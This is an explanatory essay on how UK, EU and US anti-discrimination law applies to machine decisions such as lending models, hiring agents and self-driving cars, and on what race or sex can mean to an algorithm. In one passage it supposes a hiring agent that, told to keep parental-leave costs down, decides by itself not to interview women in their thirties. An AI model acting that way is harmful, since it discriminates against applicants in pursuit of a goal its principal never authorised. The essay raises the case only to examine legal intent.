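# Protected Characteristics as Criteria in Machine Decisions

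## Protected characteristics and machine decisions

Anti-discrimination law forbids or limits unequal treatment on grounds such as race, religion, sex and age, which lawyers call protected characteristics. Legislators wrote most of the rules with human decision-makers in mind, such as employers who hire, bank managers who lend and officials who grant benefits. Autonomous systems now do much of that work. These are machines that decide individual cases, or act, without a person making each decision. Software ranks job applicants and approves loans, and cars drive through cities with nobody at the wheel.

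The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, notes in its guidance on AI that UK equality law protects people from discrimination by a human, an automated system or a combination of the two. It is much less clear what an automated system must do to comply. The first difficulty is that there is no single list of protected characteristics.

### Which characteristics the law protects

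The UK's main anti-discrimination rules are in one statute, the *Equality Act 2010*, which lists nine protected characteristics. The European Union has four main directives, which require member states to pass national laws that meet a common minimum; *Fair Enough?*, by Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, sets them out by sector and ground. The US Congress has also passed separate statutes for different sectors. The main ones are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for employment, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for lending, in the Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* subchapter.

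| Law | Where it applies | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Work, services and public functions, premises, education, associations (not every characteristic counts in each) | Race; sex; age; disability; religion or belief; sexual orientation; gender reassignment; pregnancy and maternity; marriage and civil partnership |
| EU Directive 2000/43 | Employment, social protection, healthcare, education, goods and services | Race and ethnic origin |
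| EU Directive 2000/78 | Employment | Religion or belief; disability; age; sexual orientation |
| EU Directive 2004/113 | Goods and services | Gender |
| EU Directive 2006/54 | Employment | Gender |
| US Title VII | Employment | Race; color; religion; sex; national origin |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | Race; color; religion; national origin; sex; marital status; age; income from public assistance; good-faith use of rights under the credit statute |

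The short US employment list is a little misleading because other federal statutes cover age and disability at work, and in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination under Title VII. EU member states may also go further than the directives.

The same decision can be lawful in one place or sector and unlawful in another. A lender that marks applicants down because their income comes from public assistance breaks US credit law, but neither the British list of protected characteristics nor the EU directives mention the source of a person's income. An employer in the EU may not reject an applicant because of her religion, but the directives do not ban a shop or an insurer from rejecting a customer for the same reason. Poverty falls outside the directives, as Weerts and colleagues point out in *Law: Fairness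 and Discrimination*, even though many people worry that algorithms treat the poor differently.

The categories also vary in how easily a developer could record them. Whether someone is married is a matter of public record. Disability, under the Equality Act, depends on whether a physical or mental impairment has a substantial and long-term adverse effect on a person's normal day-to-day activities, which somebody has to judge. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, and a person's nationality, for example, can differ from their national origins. An age group can be any range of ages, so a hiring program might treat the over-50s as a group no worse than everyone else but treat the over-60s much worse; Regoli and colleagues warn that the choice of grouping can change the result of a fairness check. The word "attribute" will mean the variable in a dataset or program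 that records a characteristic, or is meant to, as distinct from the characteristic itself.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. An engineering firm discriminates directly if it rejects a qualified woman because it would rather hire a man. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, the comparison is with how the firm treats "or would treat" others, so she need not find an actual man who got the job. The victim usually need not have the characteristic. A recruiter who rejects a man in the mistaken belief that he is Muslim still discriminates because of religion. This matters for software that guesses people's characteristics, because it can guess wrong.

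Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a police force that bars applicants shorter than 1.70 metres. The rule applies to everybody and does not mention sex, but it excludes a large majority of women. In Britain, a woman who challenges it must show that the force applies the rule to men as well, or would apply it to them, that the rule puts women at a particular disadvantage, and that it puts her at that disadvantage. If she does, the force loses unless it can justify the rule. Such a claim can be based on any of the nine protected characteristics except pregnancy and maternity. Since January 2024, people outside the disadvantaged group can also sue if the rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage, so a man of 1.65 metres may also have a case.

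The nearest US terms to direct and indirect discrimination are disparate treatment and disparate impact. US lawyers usually describe disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, whereas the British statute refers only to treatment "because of" the characteristic. Under Title VII, it is enough that race or another listed characteristic was "a motivating factor", even if other factors played a part.

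In disparate impact claims, the U.S. Code normally requires the complainant to identify the particular employment practice that causes the disparity. But if she can show that the elements of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter a good deal for a machine-learning model whose hundreds of inputs act together. According to Weerts and colleagues, US courts rely heavily on statistical evidence, while European judges look at the context and often do without statistics.

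US disparate-impact law is also shrinking. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from the federal lending rules in April 2026 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*), and the change is now being challenged in court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to dropping its own disparate-impact guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

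The defences matter as much as the definitions because they determine when a disparity is lawful. In Britain, an employer can justify an indirectly discriminatory rule by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law has much the same test, and it requires a decision-maker who could achieve the same aim in a less discriminatory way to do so. For example, a police force that wants strong officers could test strength instead of measuring height. In the US, an employer must show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The employer can still lose if the complainant proposes a suitable alternative practice and the employer refuses to adopt it.

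Direct discrimination is much harder to defend than indirect discrimination. British law allows no general justification for it, except that an employer may justify treating people differently because of age in the same way it would justify an indirectly discriminatory rule. A firm can therefore ask a court to weigh its reasons for a fixed retirement age, but it cannot justify refusing to hire Black applicants this way.

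For some jobs, the characteristic itself is a requirement. A rape crisis centre, for example, may want a female counsellor. Under Schedule 9 of the *Equality Act 2010*, the employer must show that being a woman is an occupational requirement given the nature or context of the work, that applying it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and that the applicant does not meet the requirement. The US equivalent, the bona fide occupational qualification, must be "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of the business, and it covers religion, sex and national origin but not race or color. A theatre casting a historical role by race could therefore invoke the British defence, but Title VII has no equivalent for race and also rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

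### How a machine reaches a decision

All these rules concern the decision criterion, the fact about a case on which a decider bases the outcome. The criterion in the police example is easy to see because somebody wrote it down, but most modern systems have no written criterion.

The ICO gives the example of a bank that wants to automate its lending. The bank collects records of previous borrowers: their occupation, income and age, and whether they repaid. A training program then builds a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The program runs the formula on the old cases, compares the predictions with what the borrowers did, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. The finished model turns a new applicant's details into a score, say a 0.83 chance of repayment. The bank sets a threshold, perhaps 0.75, and approves everyone above it. People choose the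 records, the outcome to predict and the threshold, while the training program sets how much each fact counts.

A model can produce unequal results without anyone intending it. The ICO's hypothetical bank finds in testing that its model gives women lower scores. One possible cause is that few women applied in the past, so the model fits men's records more closely and may underrate women even if the women in the data repaid more often than men. Another is that the records reflect past prejudice. The ICO adds that the lower scores may still be lawful if the bank can show that using the system is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

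In 2017, Amazon was developing a hiring model that marked down CVs mentioning such things as a women's chess team. Amazon says it never used the model. Weerts and colleagues see two possible explanations. Past hiring decisions may have been a poor measure of how good the applicants were, so the model copied the recruiters' bias. Or fewer suitable women may have applied, because society had discouraged them from technical work.

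They also ask how an EU court would have classified the model had Amazon used it, and the answer is unsettled. Penalising words associated with being a woman looks like indirect discrimination, but a court could call it direct if it found those words "inextricably linked" with sex. The classification matters because a court might accept the model's accuracy as a defence to indirect discrimination, but accuracy is hardly a defence to direct discrimination.

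A language model is a large neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a text one fragment at a time. A language-model agent is such a model inside a program that lets it act. For example, an employer might use an agent to screen applicants. The program gives the model a written instruction ("find five people to interview for this post"), the text of each application, and a list of available actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. The model writes the next step, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and this repeats until the agent has sent the invitations.

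The process need not include a field for sex or race. The model receives a name, a school, a gap in employment and a mention of a church choir along with the qualifications, and any of these can affect the words it generates. There may also be no score or threshold. The agent may write a reason for its choice, but that reason is also generated output and need not match what produced the choice.

A self-driving car makes decisions about people who never applied for anything. In a common design, software uses readings from cameras, radar and laser sensors to identify the objects around the car and estimate their positions and speeds. It then predicts where each object will go in the next few seconds. A planner generates many possible paths, gives each a score that rises with collision risk, traffic violations and passenger discomfort, and picks the path with the lowest score. The cycle repeats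 many times a second. Some newer cars replace several of these stages with a single network. Whether age or sex can affect the decision depends on the design. A system that labels an object only as "pedestrian" has no attribute for either, while one that separates children from adults, perhaps because children run into the road, has a rough attribute for age.

### Notation, and two measures of equal treatment

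Four symbols help describe such systems precisely. A is the protected characteristic, for instance 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. X is everything else the system receives: income and occupation for the bank, the whole application for the agent, the sensor readings for the car. Y is the true outcome that the decision is meant to track, such as whether the applicant would repay (1) or not (0). Ŷ, pronounced "Y-hat", is the decision, where 1 is the favourable one. A model that does not receive A as an input is called blind. Even a blind model may receive information about A, because X may contain proxies, which are permitted variables that carry such information.

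Computer scientists have used these symbols to define many measures of fairness, and two of them come up constantly. Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The expression on the left is the probability of a favourable decision among people for whom A is 0. If the bank approves 60% of men, it must approve 60% of women. Equal opportunity means equal rates of favourable decisions among the qualified members of each group:

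P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

This criterion compares only applicants who would repay. If 90% of the men who would repay get loans, 90% of the women who would repay must get them too, regardless of the approval rates among applicants who would not repay.

A lender can satisfy equal opportunity and still fail demographic parity. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and that 80 of the men and 50 of the women would repay. A bank with perfect foresight approves exactly those 130 people. It satisfies equal opportunity, since every qualified applicant gets a loan, but it fails demographic parity, since it approves 80% of men and 50% of women. To reach parity, it must knowingly make at least 30 wrong decisions. It could lend to 30 women who will default, refuse 30 men who would have repaid, or do some of each by approving both groups at the same rate between 50%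 and 80%. The ICO notes that equalising approvals may prevent a discriminatory outcome but may also increase the number of errors.

Defenders of demographic parity can reply that Y may be unreliable. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In hiring, the recorded "true outcome" is often just an earlier manager's judgment, as it may have been at Amazon. Equal opportunity is only as good as the record of who was qualified. Demographic parity does not use that record, but it ignores real differences in qualification along with the false ones. It also has little point for some machines. If Y is whether a pedestrian is in a car's path and Ŷ is whether the car brakes, equal opportunity requires the car to brake as reliably for one group as for another, which is surely the right goal.

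Neither formula appears in the statutes. Weerts and colleagues tell computer scientists not to expect legislation to set a fairness metric with a threshold value, because European courts care more about the reasons for a design than about its numbers. A large gap in approval rates may help to show a disadvantage, but whoever made the decision may still justify it. Some ways of closing the gap are themselves unlawful. The simplest way to equalise the rates is to use different cutoff scores for different groups, but the U.S. Code forbids employers to do this by race or sex on employment tests. Regoli and colleagues, most of whom work on AI at an Italian bank, conclude that simply demanding fair algorithms means almost nothing until society has made several further choices.

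An employer can tell a manager "do not decide by race" and expect to be understood, but a programmer has to turn the instruction into specific operations on data. She could delete race from the inputs. She could also remove whatever in the other inputs reveals race, though little useful information may remain. She could require that the decision stay the same if the applicant's race, and nothing else, had been different, provided she can specify what "nothing else" covers. Or she could equalise approval rates or error rates across racial groups, for which she needs to know everyone's race. These programs will accept and reject different people, so she has to determine which one the instruction requires.

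## Whether race, sex or religion means anything to an algorithm

A hiring program does not seem to know what a religion is, which suggests that an instruction not to decide by religion is empty, or at least unfinished, when a machine has to follow it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A program operates on coded values, such as a 1 in a column headed "sex".
2. Its output depends on those values and their statistical relations to other values, not on what any label stands for.
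3. A protected characteristic gets its content from law and social practice.
4. So a rule that names the characteristic specifies no operation for the program until people choose a variable to stand for it, a way to measure that variable, and a test of whether the decision depends on it in the forbidden way.

Regoli and colleagues give the example of a team building a program to rank job applicants. The team takes care over gender and nationality, which it knows from the application form. Then the boss points out that the team has no control over discrimination by religion or political opinion, because the form didn't cover them. To check for religious bias, the team would have to record applicants' religions, which it otherwise has no reason to hold.

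### The relabelling experiment

A small experiment shows why it is plausible that labels do no work. Suppose that a bank has records of 200 past borrowers, in which 1 stands for a woman and 0 for a man:

| Group | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Women, high income | 45 | 5 |
| Women, low income | 35 | 15 |
| Men, high income | 40 | 10 |
| Men, low income | 20 | 30 |

A training program uses these records to build a decision tree, a model that sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. At each stage the program picks the question that best separates the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. The first question here is about income, because 85% of high-income borrowers repaid and only 55% of low-income ones did, a wider gap than the one between women (80%) and men (60%). The second question, within each income group, is whether the sex code is 0 or 1. The bank approves an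 applicant if most past borrowers with the same income level and sex code repaid, so it refuses low-income men and approves everyone else.

If the bank swaps the codes, so that 0 stands for a woman and 1 for a man, and trains a new tree, the program picks the same questions in the same order because it counts the same people in the same groups. The first tree refused low-income applicants coded 0, and the second refuses those coded 1, who are the same men. Every decision stays the same, as it would if the bank renamed the column "blood type."

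The retraining is essential, because if the bank swapped the codes of new applicants but kept the old tree, it would start refusing low-income women and approving low-income men. The number 0 has no meaning of its own, but the association the program found between 0 and default determines who gets a loan.

Many other models behave the same way. A formula might compute a score as a + b·s, where s is the sex code, b is its weight and a covers everything else. After the swap, the code is s′ = 1 − s. Changing the sign of the weight and adding b to a produces the formula (a + b) − b·s′, which gives every applicant the same score as before.

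Relabelling can change decisions when there are more than two groups. Suppose a clerk codes white applicants as 1, Black applicants as 2 and Asian applicants as 3, and a decision tree can split applicants only by whether their code is above or below some number. One split can separate white applicants or Asian applicants from the rest, but not Black applicants. If the clerk had coded Black applicants as 1, one split could separate them, and a tree limited to a single split on race might decide differently. The change would come from the arbitrary order of the codes, which the program treats as quantities, and not from anything about race itself. Programmers usually avoid the problem by giving each group its own column.

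Ages have a real order. A 63-year-old has lived longer than a 62-year-old whatever anyone thinks about old people, and a program can use that fact without relying on a social convention. The argument is therefore weakest for age, although people still have to decide which age differences the rule forbids the program to use.

### Words that carry associations

The argument is also harder to defend when the coded values are words. A language model represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, which training adjusts. The numbers for "woman" come to reflect the jobs, adjectives and stories that people put near the word. If news reports in the training text mention terrorism near "Muslim" far more often than near "Methodist", the numbers for those words will tend to reflect that too. Swapping one word for the other in an otherwise identical job application can then change the model's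 recommendation.

*Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* notes that Amazon's abandoned hiring tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's". Karvonen and Marks later found directions in language models' internal activations that track an applicant's apparent race and sex. Suppressing these directions reduced bias in the models' hiring decisions.

In principle, the relabelling experiment also works on a language model. If someone swapped the codes for "woman" and "man" throughout the training text, swapped the corresponding starting weights and trained the model again, it would make the same decisions as before on applications written in the new code. So the model still works only with codes and the relations between them. But those relations come from an enormous amount of what people have written about women and Muslims, and that writing is a good part of the social practice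 that gives the categories their content. It seems misleading to say that such a model has no contact with what "Muslim" means.

Some philosophers think a word's meaning lies in how people use it among other words, and they may accept that "Muslim" means a fair amount to a model. Others think meaning requires a connection to actual Muslims and mosques, so they may conclude that the word means nothing to the model. An employer does not have to settle the question, because both groups can accept that replacing the word with another may change who gets an interview.

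Language models also cast some doubt on the conclusion that a rule naming a characteristic specifies no operation. An employer can write "ignore the applicant's religion" in an agent's instructions, and this may well change what the agent does, because the training text contains a great deal about religion and about ignoring things. But nobody can tell from the instruction what the change will be. The agent might disregard the word "Muslim" and still mark down an applicant who volunteers at a mosque, or it might overcorrect and favour her. To find out, the employer has to test the agent, choosing which details to vary and which outcomes to compare. The employer therefore still has to make the choices that, according to the argument, the rule leaves open.

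### Where the categories get their content

A school admissions case shows how much of a characteristic's meaning can come from law. JFS, a Jewish school in London, gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognised as Jewish. It refused a boy because he was not descended through his mother's line from a woman the office recognised as Jewish. In *R (E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), the UK Supreme Court treated the factual criterion as clear. The hard question was whether it referred to religion, which a faith school could lawfully use, or to ethnic origin, which it could not. The majority chose ethnic origin. An admissions program with a column for the mother's status would have computed the same result before and after the judgment, but its developers could not have known for certain which protected characteristic the column recorded until the court ruled.

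In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Hanna, Denton and colleagues object that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height. Social scientists widely regard race as a social construction, which means that historical events, laws and institutions produced the categories and could have produced different ones. Hanna and colleagues still consider race real, and describe it as a relation between people and institutions, with large material effects.

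Their argument has a practical consequence for anyone who fills in a data column, because "race" can refer to several quantities. They reproduce a scheme by Roth, which includes the following:

| Dimension | How researchers usually measure it | What it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, social networks |
| Self-classification | A box on a form | Population change, rates of illness |
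| Observed race | An interviewer's judgment | Discrimination, housing segregation |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, access to health care |

The race a person reports can differ from the race others perceive, and the choice between them can change the result of an audit. Suppose a recruiter sees 40 of 100 applicants as Black and interviews 10 of them, along with 30 of the other 60. The interview rates are 25% and 50%, a gap of 25 percentage points. But only 20 of the 40 ticked "Black" on the application form, and 5 of those 20 got interviews. The rest ticked "mixed" or "other". An auditor who uses the form compares 5 in 20 with 35 in 80 and finds a gap of about 19 points. This gap is smaller because the recruiter reacted to the race he perceived, while the form puts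 20 of the applicants he saw as Black in the comparison group.

Observed race is the natural choice for auditing a human recruiter. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) explains that most research on the causal effects of race treats them as effects of perceiving race. The counterpart for a machine is less clear. A program that reads CVs receives a name and a school but no face or accent. A vision system receives a face, and Hanna and colleagues note that observed race and phenotype are then the same, since the system has only appearance to go on.

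Researchers often do not know what the race column in their data represents. The best-known dispute in the field concerns COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black and white defendants received high scores at different rates, and the developer defended the program with its own analysis of the same records. The records came from a Florida sheriff's office and used six racial categories, including "Hispanic". One of the ProPublica journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. Police elsewhere may record race from what people call themselves, from state records or from an officer's impression, and the same person's race can differ between records in a single jurisdiction.

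Official categories are not stable either. Until the 1950 census, US enumerators recorded the race they thought people had, and in 1960 the census began to ask people to identify their own. A researcher who joins the two series therefore mixes two different measurements in one column. In 1977 a federal directive listed Hispanics as one of five groups, but a 1997 revision made Hispanic origin an ethnicity, separate from race, and let people report more than one race. Studies have found that a person's self-identification can shift with an arrest record or a change in class position, so in research on arrests, the outcome may have influenced the attribute.

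Computer scientists have not agreed on their own scheme for classifying race. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, by Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, examines 60 papers from a leading fairness conference between 2018 and 2020. Abdu's (2023) summary of the study reports 14 different ways of classifying race, sometimes with more than one in the same paper.

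Benthall and Haynes propose dropping the official racial categories and having a program derive race-like groups from data on spatial segregation, so that developers could correct for segregation without repeating the state's labels. Hanna and colleagues like the attention to a particular inequality but reject replacing the official categories. Groups based on where people live may be of little use for studying courts or workplaces, and people will read the new groups as races anyway, much as customers of ancestry-testing companies do with their results. More fundamentally, employers and police officers act on race as it exists, so an auditor who measures something else may miss what they do.

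### Race as a social position

Lily Hu, a philosopher at Yale, draws a more radical conclusion from social construction. In *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2024) asks when a decision based on something correlated with race counts as a decision based on race. The usual approach is to separate the causal effects of race from other influences. Hu gives a "thick constructivist" account, in which having a race means occupying a social position that society assigns on the basis of physical traits and that certain statistical regularities indicate. Hu therefore argues that acting on the correlations that make up this position is acting on race.

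If she is right that race consists partly in statistical relations, a program that uses those relations responds to race itself, even if its data has no column for race. The no-meaning argument is then much less reassuring, because its defenders say that a program responds only to statistical relations, as if race were something separate behind them.

Wealth, schooling, neighbourhood and contact with the police all correlate with race in the United States. If every one of these correlations helps to constitute race, nearly any loan decision is based on race, and the line between direct and indirect discrimination disappears. Hu's account covers only the correlations that constitute the position, but a developer who accepts it still needs to know which correlations those are.

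*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) models race as a high-level summary of lower-level features, somewhat as temperature summarizes the motion of molecules, and allows that summary to be a cause of worse treatment. The modeler must list the features that make up race, and critics can then challenge the list on factual or moral grounds. Two people may still disagree about whether a lender discriminated, but they can see which item on the list they disagree about. I think this is the more useful approach for a developer, though it supports the original conclusion as much as it answers Hu's critics, because people have to choose which features make up race before the program can use them.

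### Meaning and intent

Whether race means anything to a machine is a separate question from whether hostility shapes its decisions. A bigoted programmer can write a line of code that rejects everyone with a 1 in the seventh column, and the program will apply that hostile rule without understanding what the 1 stands for. A language model, however, may have learned a great deal about Islam and still treat Muslim applicants like everybody else.

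Intent can also exist without hostility. Suppose an employer tells an agent to keep the cost of parental leave down, and the agent decides to do so by not interviewing women in their thirties. It has selected by sex as a means to an end, though nobody involved dislikes women. A US court might have to decide whether the agent's plan counts as the employer's intention, because intention matters a good deal in some US doctrine.

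In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans preference for civil service jobs at a time when almost all veterans were men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that the Court declined to treat the preference as sex discrimination, partly because it saw no evidence that the legislature had adopted it to keep women out.

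A hiring model can copy old prejudices even though it has no purpose of its own and the employer may be dismayed by the result. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth et al., 2024) reports that most scholars see no disparate treatment here unless the model receives the protected attribute or someone chose its inputs to disadvantage a group. A rejected woman would then have to rely on disparate impact, which Title VII still provides for but federal agencies are cutting back. But a lack of hostility does not protect a US lender that uses sex as an input to its model, because an explicit classification can be enough for disparate treatment.

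Edwin Eboigbe's paper on code, data and design (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination*, 2026) sorts US cases by where the discrimination came from. A rule deliberately written into the code falls under disparate treatment, while a pattern the system learned from skewed records falls under disparate impact. When the cause is a design choice that nobody tested, such as which outcome to predict, Eboigbe finds only an underdeveloped theory that the developer had a duty to investigate.

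British judges took a different approach in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990) HL*. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, and their local council let people of state pension age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so she got in free and he paid. The Court of Appeal found no sex discrimination because it looked at the council's subjective reason for the policy. The House of Lords, then the highest court, disagreed by a majority. The employment-law publisher XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* summarises the decision as holding that intention, motive, reason and purpose were all irrelevant, and that the question was whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex. A ticket machine programmed with the two pension ages would also have charged him, and its lack of a motive would make no difference under this test.

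The UK Supreme Court took the same approach in the JFS case. Once a court finds that ethnic origin was the factual criterion for a decision, the motive is irrelevant, and the discriminator need not realise that it is discriminating. Lord Phillips, the court's president, said that there might well be a defect in a law that forbids direct discrimination and allows no defence of justification, according to a case report in LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*.

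In Britain and the EU, a decision-maker's thinking can still matter when the criterion is not plain. UKSCBlog's *Case Comment* explains that two of the judges in the JFS case, Lord Mance and Lord Clarke, described two routes to direct discrimination. One applies when the criterion is inherently discriminatory, like the pension age. The other, which Weerts and colleagues call subjective discrimination, applies when the characteristic influenced the decision-maker's thinking, even subconsciously. A neural network may have no criterion that anyone can read and no thinking for a judge to examine. Weerts and colleagues find no clear test in the case law that could be applied to a machine, because judges have decided such cases intuitively, on the facts.

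Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that lawyers have relied too heavily on indirect discrimination and that some common kinds of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. In *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023), Kelly-Lyth points out that a worker can claim direct discrimination when a manager's implicit bias affects a decision, even if the manager is unaware of it. The EU's Court of Justice has held that an employer's failure to explain why it hired someone can count in a rejected candidate's favour. An employer who cannot explain why its model preferred one applicant to another might be in a similar position.

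Other scholars define direct discrimination in a way that makes this harder. Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, propose that it occurs when someone treats a person adversely and regards that person's characteristic as a reason to do so. A decision tree does not regard anything as a reason, so on this view a claimant would presumably have to show that the people who built or used the tree had that attitude. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect*, suggest that some well-known algorithmic cases belong to a third category.

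Moral philosophers are split in the same way. Hertweck and Heitz (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, cite Reuben Binns's point that if discrimination is wrong only when someone intends it, the concept fits automated systems badly, because people do not normally think such systems have intentions. Hertweck and Heitz turn to theories of equality instead. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, draw on structural theories of racism, which hold that the wrong lies in unequal power and its effects on subordinate groups. Whether machines have intentions matters much less for these theories, because they do not depend on human intentions either.

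### Discrimination without understanding

None of this licenses the step from "it means nothing to the machine" to "nobody is discriminated against". The decision tree in the relabelling experiment is a counterexample. Take a low-income man whom the bank refused and change only his sex code. The tree now approves him. On the test from the swimming pool case, he lost the loan because of his sex, even though the training program would have handled a column of blood types in the same way. (The test is easy to apply here because the tree uses so little information. Critics doubt that it has a clear answer when sex or race has shaped the rest of a person's record.)

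The refused man knows what sex is, and so does the bank, which chose to record it and let the training program use it. Anti-discrimination law governs how people and organisations treat others, which includes how the bank treats applicants when it uses the tree to decide on their loans. It is irrelevant that the tree cannot understand what sex is, just as it would be irrelevant that the paper on which a bank once printed its lending rules could not.

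Kelly-Lyth records that in 2018 the British government resisted a proposal for new rules on discriminatory automated decisions at work, arguing that the *Equality Act 2010* already covers decisions by computers and algorithms. Atkinson, in *Automated management digital discrimination and the Equality Act 2010*, likewise argued that the Act could cover most such cases, although no court had yet ruled on one.

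An Italian court has ruled on an algorithm that a food-delivery company used to rank its riders by reliability. Riders who missed booked shifts lost points. The program received no reason for most absences, so it treated a rider on strike or off sick the same as one who had not bothered to turn up. The company could truthfully have said that its program did not consider strikes or illness, but the evidence showed that the company already made exceptions for other reasons. When a rider had an accident at work or the platform broke down, it ran a simulation so that the rider would not lose points, as *Counterfactual fairness* describes. The court therefore treated the failure to account for other reasons as the company's deliberate choice, not a technical limitation.

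## Proxies, and groups that no law lists

The delivery company's ranking program had no input for strikes or illness, yet riders lost points for both. Similarly, when a developer deletes the column for race or sex, the other columns usually still carry much of the same information. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a city with ethnically segregated neighbourhoods, where a postcode reveals a good deal about an applicant's ethnicity. US lenders once used this link deliberately, refusing to serve neighbourhoods because of their racial make-up, a practice called redlining. Training can produce the same pattern in a model without anyone intending it.

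### How weak clues add up

Suppose half of a bank's applicants are women and half are men, and the bank has deleted the sex column from its data. It keeps several permitted variables, such as occupation and shopping habits. Each variable has a "female" value, which 80% of women have, and a "male" value, which 80% of men have. The variables are independent within each sex, so a woman's occupation, for example, doesn't help predict her shopping habits.

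Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an applicant is a woman when k variables all have the female value:

P(woman | k agree) = (0.5 × 0.8ᵏ) / (0.5 × 0.8ᵏ + 0.5 × 0.2ᵏ)

The halves cancel because the groups are equal, which leaves:

| Variables that agree | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) | 80% |
| 2 | 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) | 94% |
| 3 | 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) | 98.5% |

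Each variable multiplies the odds that a person is female by four if it has the female value, and divides them by four if it has the male value. Starting from 1:1, three female values raise the odds to 4:1, 16:1 and then 64:1.

Two of the variables indicate the same sex for 68% of applicants and cancel out for the rest, so guessing sex from both is still right only 80% of the time. The best guess is right 90% of the time with three variables and 99% with eleven.

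Real data can be less revealing than this. Postcode and school overlap, for instance, and a variable that duplicates another adds no information. Small groups are also harder to pick out. If the group makes up only 10% of applicants, one, two and three agreeing variables give probabilities of 31%, 64% and 88% that an applicant belongs to it. But a commercial model may have hundreds of inputs, and some of them reveal far more than these do.

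The effect on lending can be large. Suppose that 80% of women and 60% of men repay, that the permitted variables predict repayment only through their link with sex, and that the bank approves anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 75%. With the sex column, the model approves every woman and no men. Without it, and with one permitted variable left, the group with the value typical of women is 80% women, so 76% of that group repay (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60%). Of the other applicants, 64% repay. The model then approves 80% of women and 20% of men. With three permitted variables, it approves 90% of women and 10% of men.

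The program never works out anyone's sex. It selects these variables only because they predict repayment. Weerts and colleagues point out that if an outcome is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association.

They also look for proxies in a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census that researchers often use to test fairness methods. One column gives each person's relationship to the head of the household. Of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one are male, and of the 2,331 listed as "wife", all but three are female. A developer who deleted the sex column but kept this one could still infer the sex of 45% of the people, with four errors. Someone might miss this problem if they checked only a standard measure of association between the two columns. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is only 0.271 here, because categories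 such as "own child" reveal little about sex.

### Race in X-rays

The information can also be somewhere no human can find it. Radiologists had widely assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race. They tested the networks on new images from the same collections and on images from other hospitals.

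Their measure was the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen outsider. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The networks' AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. The networks still worked when the researchers removed the information about bone density, and a ninth of the image was usually enough. They also worked on images filtered so heavily that a person could not make out any anatomy. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature that explained the result.

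Later work has explained some of it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that one group of researchers identified race from the distribution of grey levels alone, and that another found technical settings, such as the position from which the image was taken, to be a major factor. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that models could predict age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos but could not predict race well, and attributed their limited success on race to other traits that vary with it.

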